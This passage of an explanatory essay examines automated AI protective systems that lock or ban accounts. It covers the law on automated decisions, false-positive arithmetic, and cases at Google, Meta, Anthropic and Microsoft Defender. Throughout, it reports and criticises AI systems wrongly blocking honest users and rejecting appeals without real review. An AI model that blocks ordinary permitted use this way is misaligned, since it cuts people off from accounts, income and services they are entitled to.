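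The argument that customers agreed to the terms is weaker when an account is closed permanently. Few customers read the terms and fewer can negotiate them, and someone who accepts a rule against fraud hasn't agreed to be wrongly treated as a fraudster. A rejected applicant hasn't agreed to anything, and neither have the patients who write to a nurse whose account has been closed.

The interests of other users are a better defence. A compromised account can send convincing messages to everyone in its address book, and a provider that hesitates to block it may let a thief rob several of them. Customers who have done nothing wrong also have a claim to a safe service. Protecting them can justify a block, sometimes on uncertain evidence, but it does not show that the block was harmless, just as a right to self-defence does not show that the attacker was unharmed.

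If blocking can be a harm that needs justifying, it matters how much is blocked and for how long. An AI that suspects theft could stop outgoing mail but let the nurse read her messages, which would protect her contacts and harm her much less than a full block. The owner also has to keep checking whether the reason for the block still holds.

Leaving a mistaken block in place may be more than a failure to help. The philosopher Jason Hanna argued that someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon must do so, even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. A mistaken block is much less serious, but the owner who imposed it likewise has a stronger reason to undo it than to help another customer with an equally urgent problem.

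### When does refusal become a harm?

Closing the old account seems worse than refusing a new one mainly because the holder has come to rely on it. In *The Reliance Interest in Property Revisited*, Singer (2011) describes U.S. Steel's decision to close a plant that was the mainstay of Youngstown, Ohio. The workers' union offered to buy the plant, but the company refused even to consider selling. Singer treats such long reliance as an interest that property law should take seriously, even though the workers never owned the plant.

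The nurse's dependence on her email address grew in a similar way. Twenty years ago she could have chosen another provider without losing anything. Since then she has given the address to her bank, her employer and her friends, and other services send their password resets there. Her provider encouraged this by offering an account that became more useful the more she relied on it.

Bronner (2016) argues in *The Total Artificial Heart and the Dilemma of Deactivation* that withdrawing aid can be killing if the person who gives the aid also created the need for it. Bronner uses a case from Persson and Savulescu, who imagine a machine that gives a dying patient a drug to which the body adapts so completely that stopping it causes a fatal shock. Switching the machine off kills the patient, because it introduces a new cause of death. An email provider creates a much milder dependence, and the nurse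 was not forced to accept it. Her reliance therefore gives her a claim to notice and time to move her correspondence, more than a claim to keep the account forever.

The case for calling a refusal of service a harm is much stronger when the service holds the customer's property. Refusing to take more of her money withholds a service, but refusing to return her deposit deprives her of something she already had a claim to, whether she made the deposit yesterday or in 2006.

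Alternatives matter most when the person refused is a new customer. He loses ten minutes if fifty other email providers would accept him, but he may be unable to rent a flat if the only bank that serves his town refuses him. On Woollard's account, need alone gives him no claim to the bank's property. But a company that has become the only way to take part in ordinary life has a weaker case for choosing its customers as freely as a householder chooses guests. He could end up in a similar position if many services refused him at once, even if no single company were dominant.

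A refusal can also imply an accusation. If a shop assistant tells a customer that his bank has declined his card for suspected fraud, the customer may be embarrassed and lose the assistant's trust, even if the bank releases the payment a minute later. The rejected applicant can be accused too, though his case otherwise looks most like a benefit withheld. If the provider records him as a probable spammer, he now has a record against him that he did not have when he applied. If the provider had kept no record and told him only that it was not accepting new customers, he would still have no account, but he would have no record against him either.

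## Does the law treat blocking as a decision about the person?

Courts ruling on a block usually ask whether someone made a decision about a particular person, and what that person may then demand, such as a reason or a hearing. They seldom have to settle what counts as a harm first. In the European Union, the main rule for decisions made by machines is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

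### Article 22 and its exceptions

*Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, on GDPR.eu, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. This right doesn't cover a patch, because a patch involves no decision about an individual. It may cover a lock on one person's account, depending on how much the lock affects her and whether a human had a real part in the decision.

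A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significantly" is vaguer, but the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Guidelines from European data protection authorities in 2018 say that an effect is more likely to count if it lasts a long time or shuts someone out of something important, such as a job. Article 22 probably does not apply if the nurse can undo a lock in two minutes with a code from her phone. It probably does apply if the lock keeps her from working for a month, or if her email provider closes her account permanently.

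The wording suggests a right that people must claim, but the EU's highest court has read it as a prohibition in principle. As the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, nobody has to invoke it. A company may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
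- the person has given explicit consent.

When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The owner of a protective AI might use any of these. The preamble mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but only an actual law can do so, not an owner's security policy. A bank could argue that it cannot carry out millions of payments a day without automatic checks. Consent is a weaker basis, because accepting a long list of terms is not explicit consent to a decision by software.

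### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a loan to a person with a poor score, known in the case as OQ. OQ then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. According to the National Law Review, it also argued that it had made no decision, because the lender had refused the loan.

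The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank that made the formal decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would have owed OQ nothing under Article 22.

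The same reasoning could apply to a security company whose AI only rates logins. Suppose the AI reports that someone has probably stolen the nurse's login, and the hospital's software then locks her account. If the hospital nearly always follows the rating, the security company may have made the decision, even though it changed nothing on the hospital's systems. The court set no percentage for "strongly", so a company whose customers follow its ratings in, say, seven cases out of ten cannot be sure whether it is making the decisions.

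### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the company must explain

In the next case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding asked what such information would look like.

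In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* points out that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. Telling the customer how the result would have changed with different data may be more useful. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

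If Article 22 covers the nurse's lock, the hospital might tell her that it acted because the login came from a new country, and that a login from her home would have gone through. Those details could also help a thief, so owners have a reason to limit them. The word "actually" in the court's standard may cause more trouble for a protective AI, because a large model can weigh thousands of signals and then write a fluent reason that had little to do with the result. Such a reason would not meet the standard. An owner may therefore need to record which signals led to each lock, or use only simpler, more predictable rules for serious locks.

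### Uber and Ola: a human check has to be real

Uber cut off several drivers from its app for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the company. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that most of Uber's messages to the drivers did not specify what they had done, and that Uber told every driver the decision was final. Uber said that Article 22 did not apply because its employees had reviewed the cases.

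A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from the company had spoken to the drivers about the allegations. Uber was slow to comply with the ruling, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, as reported in Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

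On the same day in April, the appeal court ruled in a case involving drivers for Ola, a competitor. The drivers, some of whom still had their accounts, wanted to see the data behind their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the court rejected the companies' argument that disclosure would weaken their security. Despite that title, the rulings concerned access to data, not employment status.

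Owners often promise to keep a "human in the loop", and these rulings make that promise harder to keep with little effort. A court would probably give no weight to the approval of an employee who approves three hundred locks an hour. The reviewer needs time, evidence and the power to say no, and should preferably hear from the person affected. Such a review takes longer than an attack. A short automatic lock followed by a proper review would fit the rulings better than an instant, final ban.

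The United Kingdom has since replaced Article 22 with its own provisions on automated decision-making. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. UK law permits most such decisions as long as the person is told about the decision and can contest it before a human. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

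### Mekić v X: restrictions that nobody announces

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, posted on X about criticism of EU plans to fight child abuse material. The post included the term "child pornography", and X's automated moderation restricted his account. He could still log in and post, but X had shadowbanned him, hiding him from search suggestions without telling him. X lifted the restriction after a review and told him the cause in January 2024.

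Mekić won twice in July 2024. In a small-claims case, the Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by not giving him proper reasons. It also awarded him damages, the first under that law according to Leerssen's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024). In the other case, the court applied Article 22 and ordered X to explain the automated decision. Pinsent Masons reports that the order covered his "reputation scores" and Guano, an internal system that logs moderation actions on an account, and that X would have to pay €4,000 for each day of delay. X appealed over access to his data and lost in April 2026, according to NL Times.

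Hidden restrictions are attractive for defence because attackers cannot work around restrictions they do not know about. After this ruling, a block in the Netherlands may fall under Article 22 even if its target can still log in. But Mekić could sue only because he noticed the restriction. An honest user who assumes that people have lost interest in her posts has no reason to ask for an explanation.

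### Will the EU loosen Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data and technology. Digital rights campaigners at EDRi (2026) objected that the draft turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The draft would also have let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The second change matters more for a protective AI. A person could review almost any suspicious login, though more slowly, so the contract exception would rarely apply under a strict reading of "necessary".

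The member states have resisted the first change and accepted much of the second. They dropped the new structure from an early compromise, a move that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the negotiators, kept the prohibition but added a preamble passage explaining that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) showed no further change to either text in June.

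EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that final talks could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. Article 22 still applies in its 2018 form. If the Council's approach becomes law, banks and email providers will find it easier to justify automatic blocks, but they will still have to offer a human review afterwards.

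### Public blacklists in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known blacklisting cases were decided under the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process. Due process usually means notice and a chance to be heard.

*Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971) began when the police chief of Hartford, Wisconsin, had notices posted in every local liquor store. They forbade the sale of alcohol to Norma Constantineau for a year because of her alleged drinking. State law let him do this without warning her or hearing her side. The Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that the government cannot attach such a degrading label to someone without giving her a chance to respond.

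Five years later, the Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Paul v. Davis*. Police in the Louisville area had sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer with names and photographs of "active shoplifters". It listed Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had once been arrested for shoplifting but never convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. The Court ruled against Davis, holding that damage to reputation does not, by itself, deprive anyone of liberty or property. Constantineau had also lost the legal right to buy alcohol. Lawyers call the requirement to show such a loss as well as damage to reputation "stigma plus".

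With both the flyer and the SCHUFA score, one organisation labels a person and leaves others to act on the label. The European judges looked at what the recipients did with the score, whereas the American judges looked at whether the police themselves had changed Davis's legal position. If a government AI circulated warnings about suspected hackers, the US Constitution might therefore not entitle the suspects to a hearing, even if many services refused them as a result.

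Most protective AIs will work for companies, where the constitutional guarantee usually doesn't apply because it binds only the state. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private utility cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity, and she argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that the company was not acting as the state, even though the state regulated it closely and it may have had a monopoly. The Constitution did apply in *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978) because the city owned the utility, and the court held that before cutting off service, the utility had to tell customers how they could dispute a bill.

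A private block can still count as the state's act if officials compel it, for instance by ordering a bank to close certain accounts. Courts apply such exceptions sparingly and have generally refused to treat large online platforms as state actors.

Constitutional rights do not bind companies directly in much of Europe either. According to IRIS Merlin (2025), an appeal court held that a Belgian politician suing Meta over a shadowban could not rely directly on his right to free expression, though the right could influence how the judges read Meta's duty to perform its contracts in good faith. Europeans are better protected mainly because the GDPR is ordinary legislation that covers companies as well as governments. Congress has passed narrower laws of this kind. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that refuses someone because of a consumer report must tell them so and name the agency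 that supplied it.

### Innkeepers, carriers and casinos

For centuries, some businesses have had a duty to serve the public. Under English common law, an innkeeper had to take in any traveller who could pay, unless the inn was full or there was another good reason to refuse, such as drunkenness. Common carriers, which offer to transport goods or passengers for the public, had a similar duty. A traveller turned away at night might have had nowhere else to sleep, and the innkeeper had offered lodging to everyone.

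A few courts have extended this reasoning. In 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that a casino could not ban Ken Uston merely for his skill at counting cards in blackjack. It held that owners who open their premises to the public may not exclude people unreasonably. Von Hirsch and Shearing later argued much the same about shopping centres. Most American states give owners more freedom, as long as they do not discriminate on forbidden grounds such as race or religion.

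The old duties mostly don't apply to online services. American telephone companies are common carriers, but in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not treat broadband providers the same way. Email providers have no general duty to accept customers, even though many people need an email address more than a landline.

### Banks have the most detailed duties

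Legislators have gone further in banking than in other fields towards requiring a reason for a refusal. Under a 2014 EU directive, anyone legally resident in the EU has a right to a basic payment account, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. A bank that offers such accounts must open one or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. It must refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, and it normally has to explain a refusal in writing. It can close the account only on listed grounds, such as deliberate use for crime or two years without a transaction.

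A separate EU directive on payments covers almost exactly what a protective AI would do to the nurse's card. A bank may reserve the right to block a card for security reasons or because it suspects fraud. It must then tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. Once the reason no longer exists, the bank must unblock the card or replace it. Banks will sometimes block honest people under these rules, but they are responsible for restoring those people's access.

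The United Kingdom has tightened its rules on closing accounts. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks and payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice, up from a minimum of two months. They must also explain the closure specifically enough for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes for free. A bank can act faster if it suspects serious crime, and it may withhold its reasons where giving them would be unlawful. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover many of the cases in which a bank would use a fraud detector, so a customer who is wrongly flagged may get neither notice nor an explanation.

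American policy has concentrated on banks' motives. In an executive order on fair banking, signed on 7 August 2025, President Trump told regulators to identify banks that had refused customers because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. He also told regulators to stop pressing banks about "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will damage a bank's image. In December 2025 a federal bank regulator reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries. The order gives customers no right they can enforce in court. It would not help the nurse anyway, because her bank does not object to her beliefs or profession and has mistaken her for a thief.

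The legal consequences of her three locks would therefore differ, and they would also depend on the country. In the EU, her bank must tell her why it blocked her card, and Article 22 could apply to a long lock on her email or hospital account. In the United States, a private email provider could close her account the same evening, and she could rely on little beyond its terms of service. European law often treats blocking as an act on the person, especially when software decides alone or the service is hard to live without. American law does so mainly when the government is responsible or when Congress has passed a law for that particular industry.

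## How often do protective systems block the wrong people?

Rights to an explanation or a review help people only after a system has wrongly blocked them. Owners seldom publish how often that happens, but a simple calculation gives a first idea. Suppose an email provider has 10 million accounts, and 0.1 per cent of them, or 10,000, belong to spammers and other abusers. Its protective AI catches 99 per cent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else.

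The AI then blocks 9,900 abusers and 49,950 honest users (0.5 per cent of 9,990,000). About 83 per cent of the blocked accounts therefore belong to honest users, even though the AI classifies more than 99 per cent of all accounts correctly.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

The result surprises most people because two different percentages sound alike. One is the share of honest users whom the AI flags, which is tiny. The other is the share of flagged users who are honest, which is large because the provider has 999 honest users for every abuser. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects them. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of abusers the AI catches and *f* the share of honest users it wrongly flags, then the share of blocked accounts that really are abusive is

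*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With the provider's numbers, this comes to 0.00099 / 0.005985, or about 17 per cent.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this rule to programs that search computer logs for signs of intruders. Its example is a small network with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day and each left traces in about ten records, about 20 of the million records would be hostile. A program that flagged all of them, and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, would still raise about ten false alarms a day, a third of its total.

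When Axelsson lowered the detection rate of a program that looks for intruders from 100 to 70 per cent, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66 to 58 per cent. When the program instead raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, that share fell to about 2 per cent. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a program can be.

The email provider's case follows the same pattern. Each row below changes one thing about the original example.

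| Change | Abusers blocked | Innocent users blocked | Innocent share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 49,950 | 83% |
| The AI catches every abuser | 10,000 | 49,950 | 83% |
| The AI wrongly flags 0.05% of honest users | 9,900 | 4,995 | 34% |
| 1% of accounts are abusive | 99,000 | 49,500 | 33% |
| 0.01% of accounts are abusive | 990 | 49,995 | 98% |
| Flagged users get a second check, which 95% of honest users and 10% of abusers pass | 8,910 | About 2,500 | 22% |

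Cutting wrongful flags to a tenth helps far more than detecting every abuser, which makes little difference. A service's owner cannot easily change the base rate of abuse across the whole service, but can focus checks on groups where abuse is more common. For example, abusers are probably much more common than 1 in 1,000 among accounts that have just sent 10,000 messages in an hour. A second check, such as a code sent to the user's phone, works well only if it relies on different evidence, because a check that looks at the same signs as the first is likely to repeat its mistakes.

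Large improvements are possible. Google says it cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80 per cent after making its policies clearer, its detection more precise and its reviews more effective. An 80 per cent cut would spare almost 40,000 people in the email example, but half of those still blocked would be innocent.

Axelsson was mostly concerned about the person who has to answer the alarms. Based on studies of power stations and paper mills, he thought most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. An operator who ignores alarms weakens security but doesn't lock anyone out. When a protective AI locks accounts by itself, no operator is there to ignore the alarms, so false alarms that would once have wasted a guard's time lock out honest users instead.

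*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for owners. Acting on every alarm is very costly, but a detector is useless if its owner ignores every alarm. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting lets more evidence arrive, but it also gives a real thief more time inside the account.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

The rates in the email example are invented. Companies rarely publish real ones, but some publish how many accounts they ban and how many appeals succeed. The July edition of Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) gives these counts for users of its Claude models in the first half of 2026, and the January edition (Anthropic, 2026) gives them for the previous half-year. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

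| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |

The overturn rate covers only people who appealed, and more than 96 per cent of the bans led to no appeal. The rate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic wrongly banned about one user in ten. Some of those who didn't appeal may have been guilty, while others may have opened a new account, switched to a competitor or never learned that they could appeal.

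Many of the banned accounts may also not have belonged to ordinary users. A spammer can use a program to open thousands of accounts and has little reason to contest each ban. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service, which isn't fraud or hacking.

Reviewers make mistakes too. They may restore a spammer who tells a convincing story, or turn down an honest person who can't prove they did nothing wrong.

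The published figures therefore leave a wide range for the number of wrongful bans. If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned 0.4 per cent of the accounts. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who won their appeals, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. The first estimate assumes that every innocent user appealed and won, and the second leaves out the effect of the spammers' programs, so the true number is probably between the two.

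From one half-year to the next, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic's detectors may have become less precise as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to overturn bans. A company could find out by having people review a random sample of all its bans, including those nobody appealed.

### Google locks out a developer

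On 28 November 2026 Noah Dunnagan, a software developer, posted a screenshot on X showing that Google had disabled one of his accounts. He had created it a few years earlier and left it unused for some time before returning to activate a free trial he had received as a gift. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, adds that he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, when Google disabled the account.

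Dunnagan lost access to the account's email, photos and files as well as to Antigravity. Google told him that the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026) reported that he could appeal and download his data, and that Google would not delete the account until October 2027. It was only a secondary account, so he suffered less than most people would.

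Google restored the account less than 17 hours after Dunnagan's post, which had drawn more than 4.6 million views by 30 November. He already knew people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and staff there stepped in. He said he hoped his case would help people without such contacts.

Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" in a public statement that Playtech's *Google i-a blocat contul din greșeală* reprinted. The company said that automated systems look for unusual signs of hijacking or abuse, much as a bank watches for fraud, and in rare cases produce a false positive. It denied that the suspension was related to Dunnagan's use of its AI tools.

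The activity gave some reason for suspicion, since a thief might revive an abandoned account and a spammer might collect free trials. But someone coming back after a long break behaves the same way, just as a nurse on holiday and a thief with her password can both log in from a new country. Even a correct hijacking alarm doesn't show whether the thief or the owner is at the keyboard. If someone had stolen Dunnagan's account, locking it would have protected him, but the notice would still have treated the account as a probable bot's.

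Google called such errors "rare" but gave no figure. Even a rare error can affect many people at Google's scale. If a service with a billion accounts wrongly suspended one in 100,000, it would lock out 10,000 people, and few of them would have a viral post or a friend at DeepMind to help them regain access.

Google promised fewer false positives and began to let more suspended users recover their accounts with a code sent by text message. This kind of second check did very well in the table, but it helps little if the user's phone has no power or service. Google also said that a temporary lock never deletes anything. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that some users disputed this, saying that emails and files were missing when they got their accounts back.

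Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that weekend that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone. He said the freeze also stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. Google would presumably count such a case as one false positive, although it affected his shopping and two sources of income.

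### Meta users accused of child exploitation

Google admitted its mistake within two days. A much larger dispute at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has continued since 2025. In the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, users describe losing their accounts over alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people had contacted the BBC about Meta's bans, and tens of thousands worldwide had complained of mistaken bans. An online petition has since passed 65,000 signatures.

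Most of these users say Meta never told them which post or message caused the ban. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, told CBS News that Meta rejected his appeal within minutes, and he concluded that no person had read it (*More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). George Dixon, an IT analyst in New Jersey, worried that the police or the FBI would come to his door.

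Meta has confirmed much less than its users allege. TechRound reported that the company admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups, but denied any wider problem. Meta has also restored some individual accounts, often after a journalist called. David, a man in Aberdeen, lost his accounts on 4 June 2025, and Meta rejected his appeal. Arise News reported that the company restored the accounts and apologised within hours of reporters raising his case on 3 July. In CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*, a family says it received a similar apology after Meta banned their daughter's account, which mostly showed her dogs.

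These apologies prove that Meta has made such mistakes, and David's case shows that an appeal can fail to correct one. They are weak evidence of how common the mistakes are, because reporters hear mainly from people who say they are innocent, and a guilty user could tell the same story. The petition doesn't settle the question either, because anyone can sign it.

An AI may sometimes correctly detect prohibited material on an account but ban an owner who didn't post it. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that hackers had seized them. If the hackers posted the material, a test of the accuracy of Meta's detector would count the ban as a success. Rodney sent identity documents and complained to a federal agency, but recovered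 the accounts only after the *New York Times* intervened.

Meta says its newer AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than its human reviewers and catch 10 per cent more violations. A spokesman said older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about. If these figures are correct, moving to the new tools is an improvement, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many mistakes remain without knowing the reviewers' error rate. In the email example, a 13 per cent cut would still leave about 43,500 innocent people blocked.

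Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would handle more of both bans and appeals. An appeal is meant to be a second check, but it loses much of its value if a similar model reviews the same evidence. The Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds, upheld the ban in its first case of this kind but raised concerns about due process.

In October, Meta admitted that its automated protections had wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on a national day of action that encouraged early voting. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the company first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its network security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

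In a lawsuit, South Carolina businessman Joe Thomas alleges that Meta mistook his AI assistant for a hacker and suspended the Facebook pages he had let it manage for about a week. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports his claim that he lost at least $25,000 of work. No court has ruled on his allegations. As more honest people let AI agents post and log in for them, automated behaviour will become weaker evidence of an attack, and detectors trained on how people used to behave online may flag more of these users.

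### One address, many people

A completely accurate detector can also block the wrong people if it blocks internet addresses that many people share. Suppose every 1,000 customers of a mobile network share one address, and again one person in 1,000 is an abuser. If abusers are scattered at random, about 63 per cent of the addresses will have at least one. An AI that blocked only the addresses that abuse came from would make no mistake about any address, but it would shut out well over half of the network's honest customers.

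Sharing on this scale is common because the older internet address system, which is still widely used, allows only 4.3 billion addresses. The 2025 Cloudflare study by Giotsas and Fayed found that websites limit shared addresses more often than others. It also found that some unshared addresses sent only automated traffic, while most shared addresses sent less than 15 per cent. Blocking a shared address therefore mostly stops people, whereas blocking an unshared address that sends only automated traffic may stop a bot without affecting anyone else.

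Cloudflare's own bot detector, which scores each request separately, did not show the same bias. The typical share of requests it labelled as automated was almost identical for the two groups, at 4.8 and 4.7 per cent. The extra limits came from rules that Cloudflare's customers had set for their websites. The number of honest people a service blocks can therefore depend heavily on whether it judges individual requests or whole addresses.

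To avoid blocking the wrong people, an owner first has to know which addresses are shared, and internet providers seldom disclose this. To train a program to recognise shared addresses, Giotsas and Fayed collected more than 200,000 that they believed providers were sharing among customers, partly by tracing data routes from about 9,000 measuring devices around the world. They also collected addresses of privacy services and ordinary unshared addresses for comparison. The most useful clue was the variety of activity from an address, because a thousand people use different devices and visit unrelated sites, while a single busy machine tends to repeat the same activity.

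The program classified 98 per cent of the test addresses correctly, which is accurate enough for websites to use it to treat shared addresses more carefully. Many websites probably have no such tool. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, warned in 2015 that blocking one shared address as a source of spam could affect a provider's "entire subscriber base".

### The harm done when abusers get through

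An owner could avoid all false positives by blocking nobody, but other people would be harmed. Even a system that removes millions of accounts misses some serious abuse. *Meta Removes Child Abuse Ads After Government Notice* (2026) reports that India's IT ministry ordered Instagram in July 2026 to disable advertisements promoting child sexual abuse material. In the same article, Meta says it had automatically removed more than 4 million suspicious accounts worldwide in the previous year.

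American states have pressed Meta on the same point. Meta recently reached a $17 billion settlement with them over the protection of minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. *Rhode Island AG Says Meta Profited From Scam Ads* (Clough, 2026) reports that Rhode Island sued the company in October for allegedly earning billions from scam advertisements, including ones for false Alzheimer's cures. A company that faces claims this large for missing abusers, but usually only complaints for banning innocent people, has a strong incentive to ban too many people.

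In the email example, the AI blocks about five innocent users for every abuser. If a block means typing in a code from a phone, those five people lose perhaps ten minutes in total, which is worth it to stop even one spammer. If a block means permanently losing a twenty-year-old account, it is worth it only if the average abuser would have done more harm than the loss of five such accounts. Some abusers would, but most spammers probably would not. This rough comparison leaves out whether it is fair to harm those five people for everyone else's safety.

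Catching the last few abusers means blocking far more innocent people for each one caught. Suppose the provider makes its AI stricter, so that it catches 99.9 per cent of abusers instead of 99 per cent but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users instead of 0.5 per cent. It then blocks 90 more abusers and another 49,950 innocent people, or 555 for each additional abuser.

For the gravest abuse, an owner may prefer 555 wrongful blocks to one missed abuser, but a more precise method is sometimes available. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to the American clearing house for such cases. About 84 per cent came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A match is much stronger evidence than a model's judgement that a new photograph looks abusive. However, hash matching cannot find new images, so owners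 who want to find children who are being abused now also need the model's less certain judgement.

False positives can also help abusers escape. At a trial in New Mexico, where the state accuses Meta of failing to protect children, an investigator testified that the company's AI was flooding investigators with false reports of child abuse. Investigating a teenager who posted her artwork leaves them less time to pursue real abusers.

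## How do AI agents behave when they are allowed to contain threats?

Organisations that use Microsoft Defender, a workplace security product, already let it disable an employee's account without human approval. Microsoft calls the feature automatic attack disruption. Its purpose is containment, which means cutting off an account, device or connection that a system flags as compromised or hostile. The main argument for automating this is speed, because an intruder with a stolen password can reach other machines within minutes.

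### Microsoft Defender disables accounts by itself

Microsoft says Defender responds to an attack in three stages. It first combines signals from devices, accounts, email and online apps into a single incident. One odd login may mean little, but it is more suspicious if the same account then tries to open dozens of colleagues' machines. Defender then identifies which accounts and devices the attacker controls, and finally cuts them off.

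Some of these actions disrupt the user's work much more than others. Disabling a user suspends the whole account. Containing a user leaves the account active but restricts what it can do on the organisation's protected devices, so some normal work can continue. Isolating a device stops most of its traffic for a limited time, but investigators can still reach it.

Microsoft claims at least 99 per cent confidence for containment actions. The figure refers to precision, the share of a detector's alarms that turn out to be real. Precision is the right figure to publish because, unlike overall accuracy, it takes the base rate into account. Microsoft calculates it from real customer activity and runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely.

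Even with high precision, Defender could still often lock out honest people. Disabling the nurse's account after a thief has taken it over is correct, but it also locks her out.

Security staff can undo every automatic action. They can also exempt particular accounts and devices in advance, although Microsoft advises against it. In the version for small businesses, attack disruption is on by default and only security administrators can release a device or user, so the nurse could not release herself. If a firm has one administrator, an action could stay in place until that person is back at work, even though undoing it takes a few clicks.

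### Acting before the ransomware arrives

In March 2026 Microsoft described an attack on a large educational institution with a couple of thousand devices. The attacker already controlled an administrator's account and took over several more in the first two days. Microsoft Defender disrupted five of these accounts, which blocked thousands of attempts to log in or open files, but it did not catch all of them.

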